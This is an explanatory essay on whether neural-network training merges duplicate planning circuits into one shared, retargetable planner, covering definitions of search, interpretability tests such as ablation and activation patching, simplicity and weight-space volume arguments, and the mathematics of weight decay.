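# Does training merge duplicate search circuits in a neural network into one?

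## What would it mean for a network to have one search routine instead of several?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its weights, which training adjusts using examples. One network can learn many tasks. If several of them require planning, meaning working out steps that lead to a goal, the network might learn a separate planning mechanism for each task or one mechanism that serves them all. Some researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their designers intend, expect training to favour the single mechanism. Testing that expectation requires definitions of search and sharing, and the literature has several of each.

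### Weights, training and circuits

A network's neurons are arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies each number it receives from earlier layers by a weight, adds up the products and passes the total through a simple function. The result is the neuron's activation. Activations change with the input, but the weights are fixed after training.

Most current language models are transformers, a design that *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) explains for non-experts. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a long list of numbers, and refines that list in a stack of blocks. Each block contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a set of neurons that works on one position at a time. Each head and MLP adds its result to a running total that all later ones can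 read.

Training starts from a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's answers are. Gradient descent works out how the loss would change if each weight rose slightly, then moves every weight a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss. Nagwekar (2025), in *Towards Guided Descent*, writes the step as

w_new = w − η∇ℓ(w)

where ℓ is the loss, ∇ℓ(w) its slope at the current weights and η the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. In practice a small random batch of examples supplies an estimate of the slope.

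Weight decay adds a second pressure. Its textbook form adds a penalty to the loss, (λ/2)(w₁² + w₂² + …). The slope of that penalty at a weight w is λw, so each step also shrinks every weight by the fraction ηλ, where η is the learning rate. AdamW, the default optimiser in many deep-learning frameworks, shrinks the weights directly, without changing the loss, as *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) explains. The two procedures are equivalent in plain gradient descent but not in Adam, the optimiser that AdamW modifies, because Adam rescales each weight's step by the recent history of its slopes, which include the slope of the penalty.

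*Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026) gives λ = 0.1 as the usual weight decay setting for language models. At a learning rate of 0.001, this removes one ten-thousandth of each weight per step, so a weight that the loss does nothing to maintain would halve in about 7,000 steps. Han and colleagues add that in large training runs, which often pass over the data only once, weight decay mainly helps training stay stable and converge. Developers don't use it to simplify circuits, though it may affect them.

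A circuit is the set of weights and units in a network that together carry out one identifiable computation. *Zoom In* (2020) argued for studying networks by reading algorithms off the connections between neurons. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) gives a small example. A Python string must close with the same type of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. One model does this with two MLP neurons that detect a quotation mark and classify it, plus an attention operation that copies the type to the end of the string. The circuit still works when the rest of the model is removed, and the model fails at the task when the circuit's few connections are removed. The circuit was this easy to isolate because OpenAI forced most of the model's weights to zero during training. In ordinary networks, most neurons seem to do many jobs at once, and circuits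 are much harder to separate.

### What counts as a search routine

johnswentworth (2022), in *What's General-Purpose Search*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, defines search by what goes in and what comes out. A general-purpose search process takes a problem or goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that solves the problem or does well on the goal. A search routine, or planner, is a part of a network that does this. It is retargetable if it will work towards a different goal when only the goal given to it changes. A*, a standard route-finding algorithm, is retargetable because it accepts any start and end point in a graph. It can also call on itself: a route from Los Angeles to Seattle contains a route from Los Angeles to Sacramento, which is the same kind of problem with a different end point. That recursion is part of johnswentworth's reason for expecting compact, retargetable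 search in trained systems.

The definition deliberately doesn't specify how search works internally. According to johnswentworth, people seldom plan by producing complete candidate plans and then rejecting the bad ones, which is how many readers had pictured search. Someone who needs groceries looks for a gap in the calendar, then picks a shop near wherever they will be at that hour. They start with the tight constraint and never consider most possible plans.

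Others use the word more narrowly. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, call a system an optimiser only if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective explicitly represented inside it. Behaviour alone can't settle whether a system meets that test, since a bottle cap reliably keeps water in the bottle without searching for anything. Oliver Sourbut, in a comment on johnswentworth's essay, objected that the broad definition seems to include matrix inversion, a fixed calculation that solves a class of curve-fitting problems without comparing candidates. *Searching for Search*, an essay from the AI safety company Conjecture, ends without a definition its contributors are happy with, though it does require a retargetable search to take its target as an input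 rather than have it built into the process.

The broad definition is more useful for the question of merging, because two copies of a matrix inversion would be just as redundant as two copies of A*, and any pressure that removes spare copies should act on both kinds of duplicate. The narrower definition matters more for questions about a system's goals.

### A network that solves mazes and schedules

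A network might be trained both to find the shortest route through a maze and to put a list of jobs in the best order, where some jobs have prerequisites and every job carries a larger penalty the later it finishes.

Both tasks are path-finding in a graph, which is a set of points with links between them. In the maze, the points are the open cells, and links join neighbouring cells. In the schedule, each point is a set of jobs already done, and each link is doing one more job whose prerequisites are in that set. If the jobs are washing vegetables, chopping them and boiling water, and chopping has to come after washing, there are six possible sets, from nothing done to everything done. They form a grid of two rows by three, like an empty room with six cells, except that the steps run only one way because a finished job can't be undone. Three paths cross the grid from corner to corner, one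 for each permitted order. The weight of a step depends only on which jobs are done and which comes next, so the path with the lowest total weight is the best schedule.

The network could therefore hold two planners, one that works on walls and cells and one that works on jobs. Or it could hold one planner and a translator for each task. The translators would turn the maze's walls or the schedule's prerequisites into a graph, then turn the planner's path into a list of moves or jobs. Routing means getting a problem to a shared circuit and the answer back to where the task needs it.

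It is unclear how much a single planner could share across tasks. Efficient search usually relies on heuristics, which are rules of thumb about where to look first. Straight-line distance to the exit is a good heuristic in many mazes but doesn't help with preparing vegetables. johnswentworth thinks heuristics tend to depend on the environment and much less on the goal within it, so it is easier to see how one maze planner could work for every exit than how it could work in a kitchen. However, a planner could generate heuristics for both by dropping some of a problem's constraints, solving the easier problem, and using its solution as a guide. Dropping the maze's walls gives straight-line distance, and dropping the prerequisites in the kitchen gives an ordering problem with a quick solution. A shared planner would need either to include this method or to get heuristics from the translators,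 in which case a good part of the skill would stay specific to each task.

Duplicate circuits are separate circuits in one network that carry out the same computation for different tasks or inputs. Merging replaces them with one circuit that serves all their tasks. If the maze planner searches outwards from the start while the schedule planner builds an order and backtracks when it gets stuck, the two are not duplicates, because they do similar work with different algorithms. Training could unify them only by replacing one algorithm with the other. A network with a single planner at the end of training may have learned only one from the start, so evidence of merging has to come from snapshots taken during training.

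### Why alignment researchers ask

Whether a network has one search routine or several affects what it means for the system to have a goal. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish the objective that a system's internal search uses from the objective an observer would infer from its behaviour. In a network with one retargetable planner, the goal is a particular input to a particular circuit. The system then has a goal in a nearly literal sense, and a researcher might find that input, read it and overwrite it. johnswentworth lists retargeting the search as a possible alignment strategy. In a network with many narrow planners, each with its own target built in, no single input holds the goal, and "goal" becomes a summary of what the planners do together. The essay *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* calls the first view goal realism and the second goal reductionism. It defends reductionism,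 partly by arguing that a separate slot for goals would use a lot of resources. One shared planner wouldn't refute reductionism outright, because the planner might have only a modest influence on what the whole system does, but it would give realists a specific mechanism to cite.

### Three things that pass for sharing

A report that a network "shares" its planner between mazes and schedules could mean that the same weights carry out the same computation for both. Merging produces sharing only in this sense.

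It could also mean that the same components take part in both tasks. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, found about 78% overlap between the attention heads that GPT-2 Medium uses to work out who receives a gift in a sentence and those it uses to name the colour of an object, though they acknowledged that they had no exact way to quantify overlap. But a head contains many thousands of weights, and a network can store more features or circuits than it has units by letting them overlap slightly, which researchers call superposition. Two search routines could therefore use the same head but share little computation, so a claim about shared components needs to specify their size. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, found that in the models they studied, even unrelated tasks overlap heavily when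 whole heads and MLPs are compared, but hardly at all when single neurons are.

The weakest claim is that internal representations look similar, meaning that the activations for related mazes and related schedules form similar patterns. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) worked out how loosely such patterns relate to function in a network simple enough to analyze exactly. It has two layers and no nonlinear step, so an input x produces hidden activations h = W₁x and an output W₂W₁x. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ changes the hidden activations to Qh but leaves the output unchanged, because Q⁻¹Q cancels. With enough of this freedom, Braun and colleagues could arrange the hidden activations for a set of items in the shape of an elephant while the network still gave the right answers.

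They also found an exception. Among all the solutions to a task, those with the smallest total squared weights share one fixed pattern of similarities between inputs, which the training data completely determine. Weight decay favors small weights, so if a network trained with it held two entirely separate planners that had learned from equivalent problems, their patterns might well match simply because each had reached a small-weight solution. At least in this linear setting, one would expect similar representations from duplicates as much as from a merged circuit.

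### Telling them apart

Removing a circuit is the more direct test. A researcher finds the circuit that the network uses for mazes, sets its activations to zero or to their average value, and measures how far accuracy falls on schedules. If accuracy holds up, the network has another way of planning schedules. If it collapses, the two tasks depend on something in common, which could be a planner or general machinery that reads the input or formats the output. Li and Subramani therefore compare the damage across a range of related and unrelated tasks. They also remove random sets of parts of the same size and type, since removing that much of the network does some harm whichever parts are chosen. For the maze network, a sensible control would be a task without planning, such as naming capital cities. If accuracy on that task collapses as well, the result is not evidence of a shared planner.

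Removal can also mislead in the other direction. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe backup components that do little until another part fails and then take over much of its work. In one study, they made up for about 70% of the lost effect. A spare planner could plausibly act as such a backup. If a researcher removed the maze planner, maze accuracy might hardly drop because the schedule planner took over its work, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that the maze planner never mattered.

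The other test copies an internal state from one run of the network into another. In Lincroft and colleagues' example, a model is given a sentence about which city the Colosseum is in and completes it with "Rome". Replacing one activation with the corresponding one from a sentence about the Eiffel Tower changes the output to "Paris", so that activation was enough to carry the difference between the two landmarks. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that this is a different kind of evidence from removing a part, which shows whether the behaviour needs that part. Copying shows whether a working state is enough to produce the behaviour in another run.

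We can use the kitchen and the six-cell room to test whether two tasks share a planner, because their graphs have the same shape. We give the network a schedule whose goal is only to have the vegetables washed and the water boiled, which corresponds to the middle cell of the room's bottom row. We then save the activations that carry this goal to the suspected planner and paste them into a run on the room, where the exit is in the far corner. If both tasks use one planner and one format for goals, the route should now stop at that middle cell. If they don't, the pasted activations land in units that the maze planner ignores or uses for something else, and the route stays the same or stops making sense. We have to paste only the activations that carry the goal, because copying a layer's full state at every position would make all later layers repeat the schedule run, however the network is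 wired.

Even if copying activations works cleanly, the network could still have two separate planners that read their goals from the same place. The case for a single planner therefore needs evidence of both a common format, from copying, and a common dependence, from removal. Preferably, it would also include a further copy made halfway through the search, when the activations hold a partial plan and no longer just a goal.

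All of this assumes that the researcher has found the right circuit. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that when a dataset mixes examples of two tasks, existing methods can return a single circuit that combines two distinct mechanisms. A researcher who pooled mazes and schedules could therefore find one planner in a network that has two, so researchers have to start by searching for circuits on each task separately.

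## Why might training compress many planners into one?

The case for merging grew out of an argument about why a trained network would contain a planner. Hubinger and colleagues reasoned in 2019 that some tasks require very complicated behaviour, that training tends to favour simple algorithms, and that a simple search algorithm can produce complicated behaviour. Their example is a long maze. A network could store the route as a list of turns, which grows with the maze, or it could store a route-finding program of fixed length. If every junction offers two ways on, a route past 5,000 junctions takes 5,000 bits to store, while a short route-finding program might take 3,000. The program is then the more compact solution, even if training uses only that one maze.

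johnswentworth extended the argument from having a planner to having few of them. If training favours compact solutions and the training problems vary, it should favour a small number of general pieces over a large number of specialised ones. Recursion adds to this. Each part of a divided problem has its own goal, so even a system with a single final goal has a use for a planner that accepts any goal as input.

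The other supporting argument is that heuristics depend on the environment, which johnswentworth attributes to constraints that apply to everything done there. For example, someone short of time has to find a free slot first, whether they are planning a workout or a trip to the cinema. This argument supports sharing within one environment more than across several.

Thane Ruthenis, in a comment on the essay, added a pressure that doesn't depend on simplicity. The world keeps producing situations for which nobody could have memorised a response, and where failure has serious consequences, selection favours generality directly. Training often works this way too, because developers avoid repeating examples. But novelty favours a shared planner only when a new kind of problem turns up, such as packing a lorry, because the network then needs a new translator but no new planner. For new mazes and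 schedules, a planner that solves any maze and another that solves any schedule would do as well as a shared one.

Hubinger and colleagues also put the case for learned search into a formula. Training has P bits of optimisation power to spend, where one bit halves the set of behaviours still in the running. Spending f(x) of them produces a planner that contributes x bits to every problem it meets. The rest goes into tuning behaviour directly, and training has to spread it over N kinds of situation that each need different behaviour. Each situation then receives

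(P − f(x))/N + x.

As the number of situations N grows, each one gets less direct tuning, but the planner still contributes as much to each, so diverse problems favour planners. The formula extends to merging planners. Separate planners for mazes and schedules take 2f(x) to learn, while a shared planner takes f(x) plus some amount t for the two translators. Sharing is better if t is less than f(x), meaning that the translators together are easier to learn than a second planner. The gain per situation is (f(x) − t)/N, so it shrinks as problems become more diverse, unless the new situations would have needed new planners as well.

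### Counting weights

The same comparison works for weights. Suppose a planner takes 1.0 million weights and a translator takes 0.2 million. Two separate planners take 2.0 million weights, while one planner with two translators takes 1.4 million, a saving of 30%. If each translator took 0.6 million, the shared design would take 2.2 million, more than two separate planners. With two tasks, sharing saves weights only if the translators together are smaller than one planner. The condition gets easier to meet as tasks are added, since each new task adds a whole planner to the separate design but only a translator to the shared one. With ten tasks and translators of 0.2 million weights, the separate design takes 10 million weights and the shared design takes 3 million.

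It isn't obvious why training would respond to this saving, since developers fix the size of a network before training starts and gradient descent doesn't directly favour leaving weights unused. johnswentworth's explanation is that unused weights can take any value without affecting the network's behaviour. In a space with one dimension for every weight, each point is a complete network. A solution that needs fewer weights fills more of this space, so training is more likely to find it. If each weight in use has to stay within a tenth of its range, freeing 600,000 weights makes the solution's region 10^600,000 times larger.

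Ivan Vendrov doubted this in a comment on the essay, arguing that if so many weights were free to vary, it should have been possible to shrink a model like GPT-3 by a factor of 10 to 100. In 2022, Vendrov put the achievable factor at about two before performance fell sharply. Lucius Bushnaq replied that if half the directions in weight space were free, that would already be a very large advantage. Bushnaq also wasn't sure that free directions line up with individual weights. A free direction may involve changing thousands of weights together, so no single weight is obviously spare.

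### What a general planner costs

Vendrov's main objection was that a short program can be too slow to be useful. One of the shortest ways to sort a list is to shuffle it until it happens to be in order, which takes about 3.6 million shuffles on average for ten items. Programmers like short programs because their own time is scarce, but gradient descent starts from a fixed number of layers and operations and looks for the weights that give the best answers within those limits. A planner uses steps and memory that could have gone into a better set of direct rules, so it has to improve accuracy more than those rules would. Vendrov made an exception for problems with few regularities to exploit, such as randomly generated mazes, where the network may have no good alternative to search.

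Planners use part of a network's budget, which is an objection to them forming at all. Once a network has two, merging them would free some of that budget. However, merging can add delay, because a problem has to pass through a translator before planning starts and the plan has to pass through another afterwards. In a network of 50 layers, translators that take up five layers at each end leave 40 for the planner.

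johnswentworth replied that efficient search doesn't work through complete candidate plans, so it costs much less than critics assume. A plan made up of 20 yes-or-no choices has 1,048,576 possible versions. If the planner can split the choices into four independent groups of five, it has only 4 × 32 = 128 options to check. Leon Lang pointed out that something still has to try the options within each group. That's fine at such a small size, johnswentworth answered, because most of the work lies in getting the problem down to it. Vendrov came away expecting algorithms like A* more than before, mainly because a planner can generate its own heuristics, but still thought the compactness argument was wrong for the networks of the time, and that recursion would help only networks that can loop.

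Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, asked why training would favor general heuristics. If a planner only ever serves one goal, training could fill it with heuristics that work only for that goal. johnswentworth again appealed to recursion, replying that the planner has to serve subgoals too. Shah accepted that a trained system could be built this way but still expected most systems to be closely tuned to their training domains, with search playing a minor role.

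Another participant in that discussion gave the example of Stockfish, a chess program. Its search procedure would work for any goal, but its speed comes from rules that estimate the chance of winning, which would help little if the goal were to keep as many pawns as possible. A general planner that considers ten moves at every step must examine a million sequences to look six steps ahead. A specialist whose rules cut the ten moves to three can look twelve steps ahead by examining about half a million. In a network with a fixed amount of compute, that difference could easily matter more than a 30% reduction in weights. A shared planner could get the same rules from its translators, but the translators would then have to be larger.

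Beren Millidge made the general version of this argument in *Orthogonality is expensive* (2023). A fully flexible system keeps its model of the world, its planner and its goal as separate, swappable parts. It has to learn and keep information that matters only for goals it doesn't currently have, and it can't use shortcuts that work for just one goal. Many trained agents instead store the results of planning as direct rules, which take little compute to run but may fail badly when the goal changes. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope use Millidge's argument in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, and add that a network trained as a whole for one task generally does better than one assembled from separately trained, reusable modules.

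That last observation is weak evidence about merging, because a shared planner that forms during training is also a product of training the whole network. Millidge was also writing about full generality, which is one end of a trade-off curve. Real systems fall at various points along that curve, and a planner shared by two tasks only has to be general enough for those two.

A general planner may need more weights than a specialised one, which can ignore everything outside its own task. Suppose a specialised planner needs only 0.6 million weights. Two specialised planners then need 1.2 million, fewer than the 1.4 million of the shared design. For three tasks, the specialised planners need 1.8 million and the shared design 1.6 million. Under these assumptions, sharing uses fewer weights only when there are three or more tasks.

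### What "simpler" could mean

The compression argument assumes that training favours simple solutions, but "simple" has several meanings. One is having a short description in a language that gives the most likely outcomes the shortest descriptions. Belrose and Pope point out in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that this meaning is nearly circular, because calling an outcome simple only repeats that it is likely. The other meanings in the literature are based on the length of a program in some fixed language, the volume of weight space a solution fills, the flatness of the loss around it, and the smoothness of the function the network computes.

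There is good experimental evidence that networks tend to learn smooth functions, whose outputs change slowly as the input changes. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) proposes a measure of simplicity bias based on this tendency. This preference exists even before training. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) summarises work in which researchers filled networks with random weights and found that the probability of getting a particular function falls roughly exponentially as the function becomes more complex.

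A preference for some functions over others can't explain why training would produce one planner rather than two if both networks compute the same function. Let w₁ be the weights of a network with one shared planner and w₂ those of a network with two copies, and suppose that both give the same output f(x) for every input x. Any score that depends only on f is then the same for both. *Renormalized Entropy from Symmetries* (Portilheiro, Liebana and colleagues, 2026) calls the set of all weights that compute one function its fiber. Since w₁ and w₂ belong to the same fiber, the fiber's total volume in weight space affects how likely training is to find f, but not which of the two networks it finds. Training can favor one network over the other only through a preference that depends on the weights themselves.

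Alternatively, the networks might differ on inputs outside the training data. Suppose the training schedules never have more than six jobs, while the mazes have hundreds of cells. A specialised schedule planner might fail at twelve jobs, whereas a planner shared with the mazes would have learned to handle longer problems. The two networks then compute different functions that agree on the training set, and a preference for smooth or otherwise simple functions could favour one of them. If a longer schedule appeared later in training, the loss would favour the shared planner directly.

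Program length depends on more than the network's function if it means the length of a program that writes out the network's weights. Two identical planners of a million weights each take barely more bits than one, because the program can describe the first and then copy it. Two planners that do the same job with different weights would take many more bits, because the program would have to list the differences. The saving of 30% therefore assumes a language without a copy instruction, in which every weight has to be listed separately.

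Vendrov had a further doubt, which was that gradient descent with weight decay selects for a small weight norm and not for a short program. Bushnaq had some mathematics suggesting that the two were roughly equivalent, and Vendrov agreed that this would be a crux. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, has since proved an equivalence for looped networks, which apply the same block of weights over and over. Each weight has to be a multiple of a fixed step δ. If K is the length of the shortest program for a function, then the smallest possible sum of squared weights for a network that computes it, divided by δ², approaches

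K / log₂ K

as K grows. The logarithm comes from the positions of the weights. Someone describing a network with n non-zero weights has to state where each one sits, which takes about log₂ n bits, or 20 bits each for a million weights. Musat showed how to construct networks that use almost all of this information.

The theorem resolves part of Vendrov's doubt, but it covers only the network with the smallest norm for a given function, and training may not find that network. Musat also thinks that the usual random distributions over weights, taken as a whole, probably don't favour short programs in the same way. Ordinary transformers don't loop within a single pass, so they can't always reuse a block of weights as a program reuses a subroutine. The equivalence also holds only as a ratio for very large K, so it could still hold if a large network contained a small duplicate.

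### How much room one planner takes up

Volume and flatness lead to a clearer conclusion about duplicates, as a small example can show. In it, each planner is a single weight that works perfectly at the value 1, and both weights, a and b, range from 0 to 2. The possible networks form a square with an area of 4. The table gives the area in which the loss stays below 0.0001 for three ways of using the two weights.

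| Arrangement | Loss | Area with loss below 0.0001 | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a plans mazes, b plans schedules | (a − 1)² + (b − 1)² | 0.0003 | 1 |
| a plans both, b is unused | 2(a − 1)² | 0.028 | ½ |
| a and b both plan both, and the network errs only if both are wrong | 2(a − 1)²(b − 1)² | 0.17 | ½ |

In this example, the shared planner fills about 90 times as much area as the two specialists, and the ratio grows as the permitted loss shrinks. This illustrates the argument for compression. But the last arrangement, which has two planners that can each serve both tasks, fills about six times as much area as the shared planner. If training favours arrangements with more volume, it might therefore turn two specialists into two generalists and keep both.

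The last column is the local learning coefficient, λ, which measures how quickly the region shrinks as the permitted loss ε gets smaller. The region's volume is roughly proportional to ε^λ, apart from a logarithmic factor that accounts for the extra area in the bottom row. A smaller λ means a simpler solution. If every weight in use has to stay close to one particular value, λ is half the number of such weights. Using the weight count, that gives a λ of 1.0 million for two separate planners and 0.7 million for the shared design.

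In a comment, Bushnaq explains the difference in terms of features, the quantities a network computes from its input. Two features are independent if their product averages to zero over the data, and the loss is flatter around a solution with fewer independent features. A specialised maze planner's features are inactive on schedules and a schedule planner's are inactive on mazes, so the product of their features is zero on every input. The two planners therefore count as separate even if they run the same algorithm. If both ran on every problem and computed the same things, their features would count only once.

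Murfet and Troiani (2025), in *Programs as Singularities*, reached a similar result for Turing machines, simple formal computers that follow instructions written on a tape. They let the machine misread its instructions with some probability and studied how the errors affect its output. Let gᵢ(x) be the number of ways a single misreading of symbol i can make the output wrong on input x. The curvature that links symbols i and j is proportional to the average of gᵢ(x)gⱼ(x) over all inputs. That average is zero if one symbol matters only on mazes and the other only on schedules.

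Two programs for the same function can therefore have different surroundings, and a Bayesian learner, which rates every setting of the weights by how well it fits the data, can favor one program over the other. Murfet and Troiani also found that when a program corrects its own errors as it runs, the correction puts an upper limit on the program's λ. The extra instructions needn't make the program more complex by this measure, which is consistent with the bottom row of the table.

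Curvature alone is a less reliable guide than λ. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) illustrates that multiplying one layer by a number and dividing the next layer by it leaves the network's function unchanged. For example, a network that multiplies its input by u and then by v might have the loss (uv − 1)². The steepest curvature is 4 at u = v = 1 and about 200 at u = 10 and v = 0.1, but the function is the same and λ is ½ at both points. A researcher who compared only curvature could mistake a difference in scale for a difference between one planner and two.

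*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) proves that, with a suitable code, the number of bits needed to describe a network well enough to encode n examples grows as λ log n. With a billion examples, log₂ n is about 30, so the shared planner, whose λ is lower by 0.3 million, takes about 9 million fewer bits to describe. But a complete message also has to encode the examples, and each one takes more bits if the network predicts it less well. Over a billion examples, 9 million bits is 0.009 bits per example, so the message with two specialist planners would be shorter if their better predictions saved more than that. The bits saved by sharing grow only with the logarithm of the number of examples, while the bits saved by better predictions grow in proportion to that number, so on this account large training sets make it easier for specialists to survive.

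The same team tested whether λ tracks compressibility in Pythia, a family of open language models, at sizes of up to 6.9 billion weights. They rounded the weights to coarser and coarser grids until the loss rose by 0.5. Over a large part of training, the number of grid levels needed to stay within that limit rose linearly with a model's estimated λ, and a linear fit explained 98% of the variation in the models they highlight. Urdshals and colleagues caution that the estimates are sensitive to settings and that the true values for models of this size are unknown. λ also rose during training, so these models were becoming more complex overall. A model could still merge two circuits while learning thousands of other things, but that can't be detected from λ alone because it is a single number for the whole model.

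### Which preference training follows

Volume matters only if training tends to land in larger regions. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, measured such regions by moving away from a trained network in many directions until its outputs changed by a set amount. They estimated that the chance of randomly drawing a network that behaves like the 31-million-weight Pythia model is one in 10^360,000,000. Networks that had overfitted their training data occupied smaller regions than networks that generalised well. We would expect this if training favours larger regions, but the comparison is between networks that compute different functions.

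Scherlis and Belrose think training probably does not sample networks strictly in proportion to volume and fit. They find it more plausible that volume determines which of several separate low-loss regions training reaches. They also suggest that adaptive optimisers such as Adam partly cancel the advantage of large regions. Language models are usually trained with AdamW, which is also adaptive, so a volume-based case for merging may be weaker for them than for networks trained with plain gradient descent.

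Pakman and colleagues compared gradient descent with random sampling. They used small image classifiers whose weights could take only two values, and estimated how accurate a typical network would be if its weights were drawn at random until it fitted all the training images. On handwritten digits, with 30 training images, a typical random solution for their basic network classified 28.5% of new images correctly, against 58.7% for gradient descent. With 600 images, the figures were 75.0% and 88.5%. Volume accounts for more of the result as the data grow, but at 600 images gradient descent still led by 13.5 points, which volume doesn't explain. Accuracy depends only on the function a network computes, so the experiment can't show whether gradient descent is more likely to find some networks than others that compute the same function.

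Portilheiro and colleagues showed how volume and weight norm can favour different networks. They analysed gradient descent with random noise and a penalty on squared weights, after it has run long enough to settle down. If the noise stays and the penalty shrinks to nothing, training favours the networks that take up the most volume. In networks of ReLU neurons, which output zero whenever their total input is negative, this favours inactive neurons so strongly that the network outputs zero for every input, even though other networks have lower loss. They call this neural heat death, and observed it in simulations of a small network. This kind of pressure could switch off a redundant planner, but it would also switch off planners that the network needs. If the noise shrinks to nothing before the penalty does, only the networks with the lowest loss remain, and training settles on the one with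 the smallest weight norm.

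## Does weight decay make one shared circuit cheaper than two copies?

Weight decay penalizes the square of each weight, so the network with the fewest weights doesn't always have the smallest penalty. Four weights of ½ have the same total penalty as a single weight of 1. Sharing a planner removes weights, but the remaining ones may have to grow. Whether the total penalty falls depends on how the planner connects to its tasks.

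### The cost of one neuron

The simplest case is a ReLU neuron with a list of input weights, w, and a list of output weights, v. As with whole layers, multiplying w by a positive number and dividing v by the same number leaves the network's function unchanged, so weight decay can rebalance the two without affecting the loss. Let |w| be the length of w (the square root of its summed squares) and |v| the length of v. The neuron's penalty is ½(|w|² + |v|²), which training multiplies by λ, the strength of weight decay. For a given product |w||v|, the penalty is smallest when the two lengths are equal, and it then equals |w||v|. For example, rescaling lengths of 4 and 1 to 2 and 2 reduces the penalty from 8.5 to 4 without changing the neuron's effect.

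*Variation Spaces for Multi-Output Neural Networks* (Shenouda, Parhi and colleagues, 2023) uses this result, the neural balance theorem, to show that weight decay encourages neurons to serve several outputs at once. Suppose one output gives the next move in a maze, another estimates how many moves are left, and both depend on whether the corridor ahead is a dead end. If each output has its own neuron with |w| = |v| = 1, the total penalty is 1 + 1 = 2. If one neuron serves both, its output weights are (1, 1), which has length √2, so the penalty is √2 ≈ 1.41, or 29% less. The penalty is lower because the network detects the dead end only once. The reduction grows with the number of outputs. For ten outputs, the total penalty is 10 with separate neurons and about 3.2 with a shared one. The penalty also falls steadily as the first neuron takes over from the second. When the first neuron supplies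 half of the second output's signal, the total is already down to 1.62.

The two neurons don't have to match exactly. Shenouda and colleagues prove that if neurons serving different outputs have similar enough input weights, replacing one with the other lowers the sum of loss and penalty. How similar they have to be depends on the data and on λ. In the maze example, the merger reduces the penalty by 0.59λ, so it lowers the sum only if it raises the loss by less than that. In one simulation they set λ to one millionth, which would limit the increase in loss to about 0.0000006. Decay that weak could merge nearly identical neurons, but not neurons that do similar work in different ways.

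That simulation is still a clear case of weight decay removing redundant parts. Shenouda and colleagues generated 50 data points with a random network of five neurons, then trained networks with 150 neurons and three outputs to fit them. With weight decay, only five neurons stayed active, and each contributed to all three outputs. With a penalty on the absolute sizes of the weights instead, 85 stayed active, and with no penalty, 130 did. Training took two million steps, each using all 50 points, so the data was repeated far more often than is usual for language models.

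Tasks that share neurons may have little else in common. *The Effects of Multi-Task Learning on ReLU Neural Network Functions* (Nakhleh, Shenouda and Nowak, 2024) studies networks that take in one number and give several outputs, each with its own labels for the same data points. For almost every dataset, the smallest-norm solution joins neighbouring points with straight lines. With N points, it needs only N − 1 neurons, and all of them contribute to every output, even if the tasks are unrelated. Each neuron bends the lines at one input value, and the norm is smaller when all outputs bend at the same places, by different amounts, than when each has its own bends. So weight decay could lead two planners to use the same neurons without giving them a common algorithm.

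Ordinary training with weight decay doesn't always find the smallest sum of squared weights that a network could have at about the same accuracy. Shenouda and colleagues trained AlexNet, an image classifier, with weight decay and then searched for a version of its last hidden layer that would lower this sum. They cut the layer from 4,096 neurons to 555, which reduced the network's summed squared weights by 16% and left its accuracy almost unchanged (72.17% before, 72.14% after).

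### Two tasks with separate inputs and outputs

In the dead-end example, both outputs depend on the same input. Mazes and schedules have different inputs as well as different outputs, so a shared neuron needs input weights (1, 1) and output weights (1, 1). Its weight decay penalty is √2 × √2 = 2, the same as for two separate neurons, because the extra connections cancel the reduction from sharing.

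Sharing a deeper stretch of the network changes the result. The following illustration reduces each layer to a single weight and leaves out the gates that a real network would need to keep the tasks apart. Each task sends a signal through a chain of L weights, one per layer, and the signal has to arrive at its original strength, so the weights must multiply to 1. The sum of their squares is lowest when every weight is 1. One chain therefore costs L, and two separate chains cost 2L. (These are full sums of squares, so they are twice as large as the neuron costs above.)

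In the shared design, each task has its own first weight, a, and its own last weight, b, and both tasks pass through the same L − 2 middle weights, m. The sum of squares is

2a² + (L − 2)m² + 2b²,

where a × m^(L−2) × b = 1. This sum has L terms (2a², 2b² and L − 2 copies of m²), and their product is always 4. Positive numbers with a fixed product have the smallest sum when they are all equal, so each term is 4^(1/L) and the total is

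L × 4^(1/L).

With two layers, the shared circuit's minimum sum of squared weights is 4, the same as for two separate chains. With four layers it is 5.66, compared with 8 for separate chains, and with ten layers it is 11.5, compared with 20. In the four-layer case, the middle weights rise to 1.19 and the outer ones fall to 0.84, because each middle weight is used for both tasks but counted only once in the sum.

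For long chains, the shared design has a weight-decay penalty of about L + 1.4, so the second task adds only about 1.4 regardless of length. This agrees with a general approximation for deep linear networks in *Bottleneck Structure in Learned Features* (2023), where the penalty is about L for each independent channel through the network, plus twice the logarithm of the product of the channels' strengths. The shared chain is one channel of strength 2, so the approximation gives L + 2 ln 2, or about L + 1.4.

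Real translators would take up more than one layer at each end. If each task needs its own weights in d of the L layers, the same derivation gives a weight-decay penalty of L × 2^(d/L) for sharing. In a 50-layer network with five-layer translators at each end, the penalty is 57 with sharing and 100 with two separate chains. If the translators took up 40 of the 50 layers, the penalty with sharing would be 87. The saving therefore depends on the fraction of layers the tasks can share.

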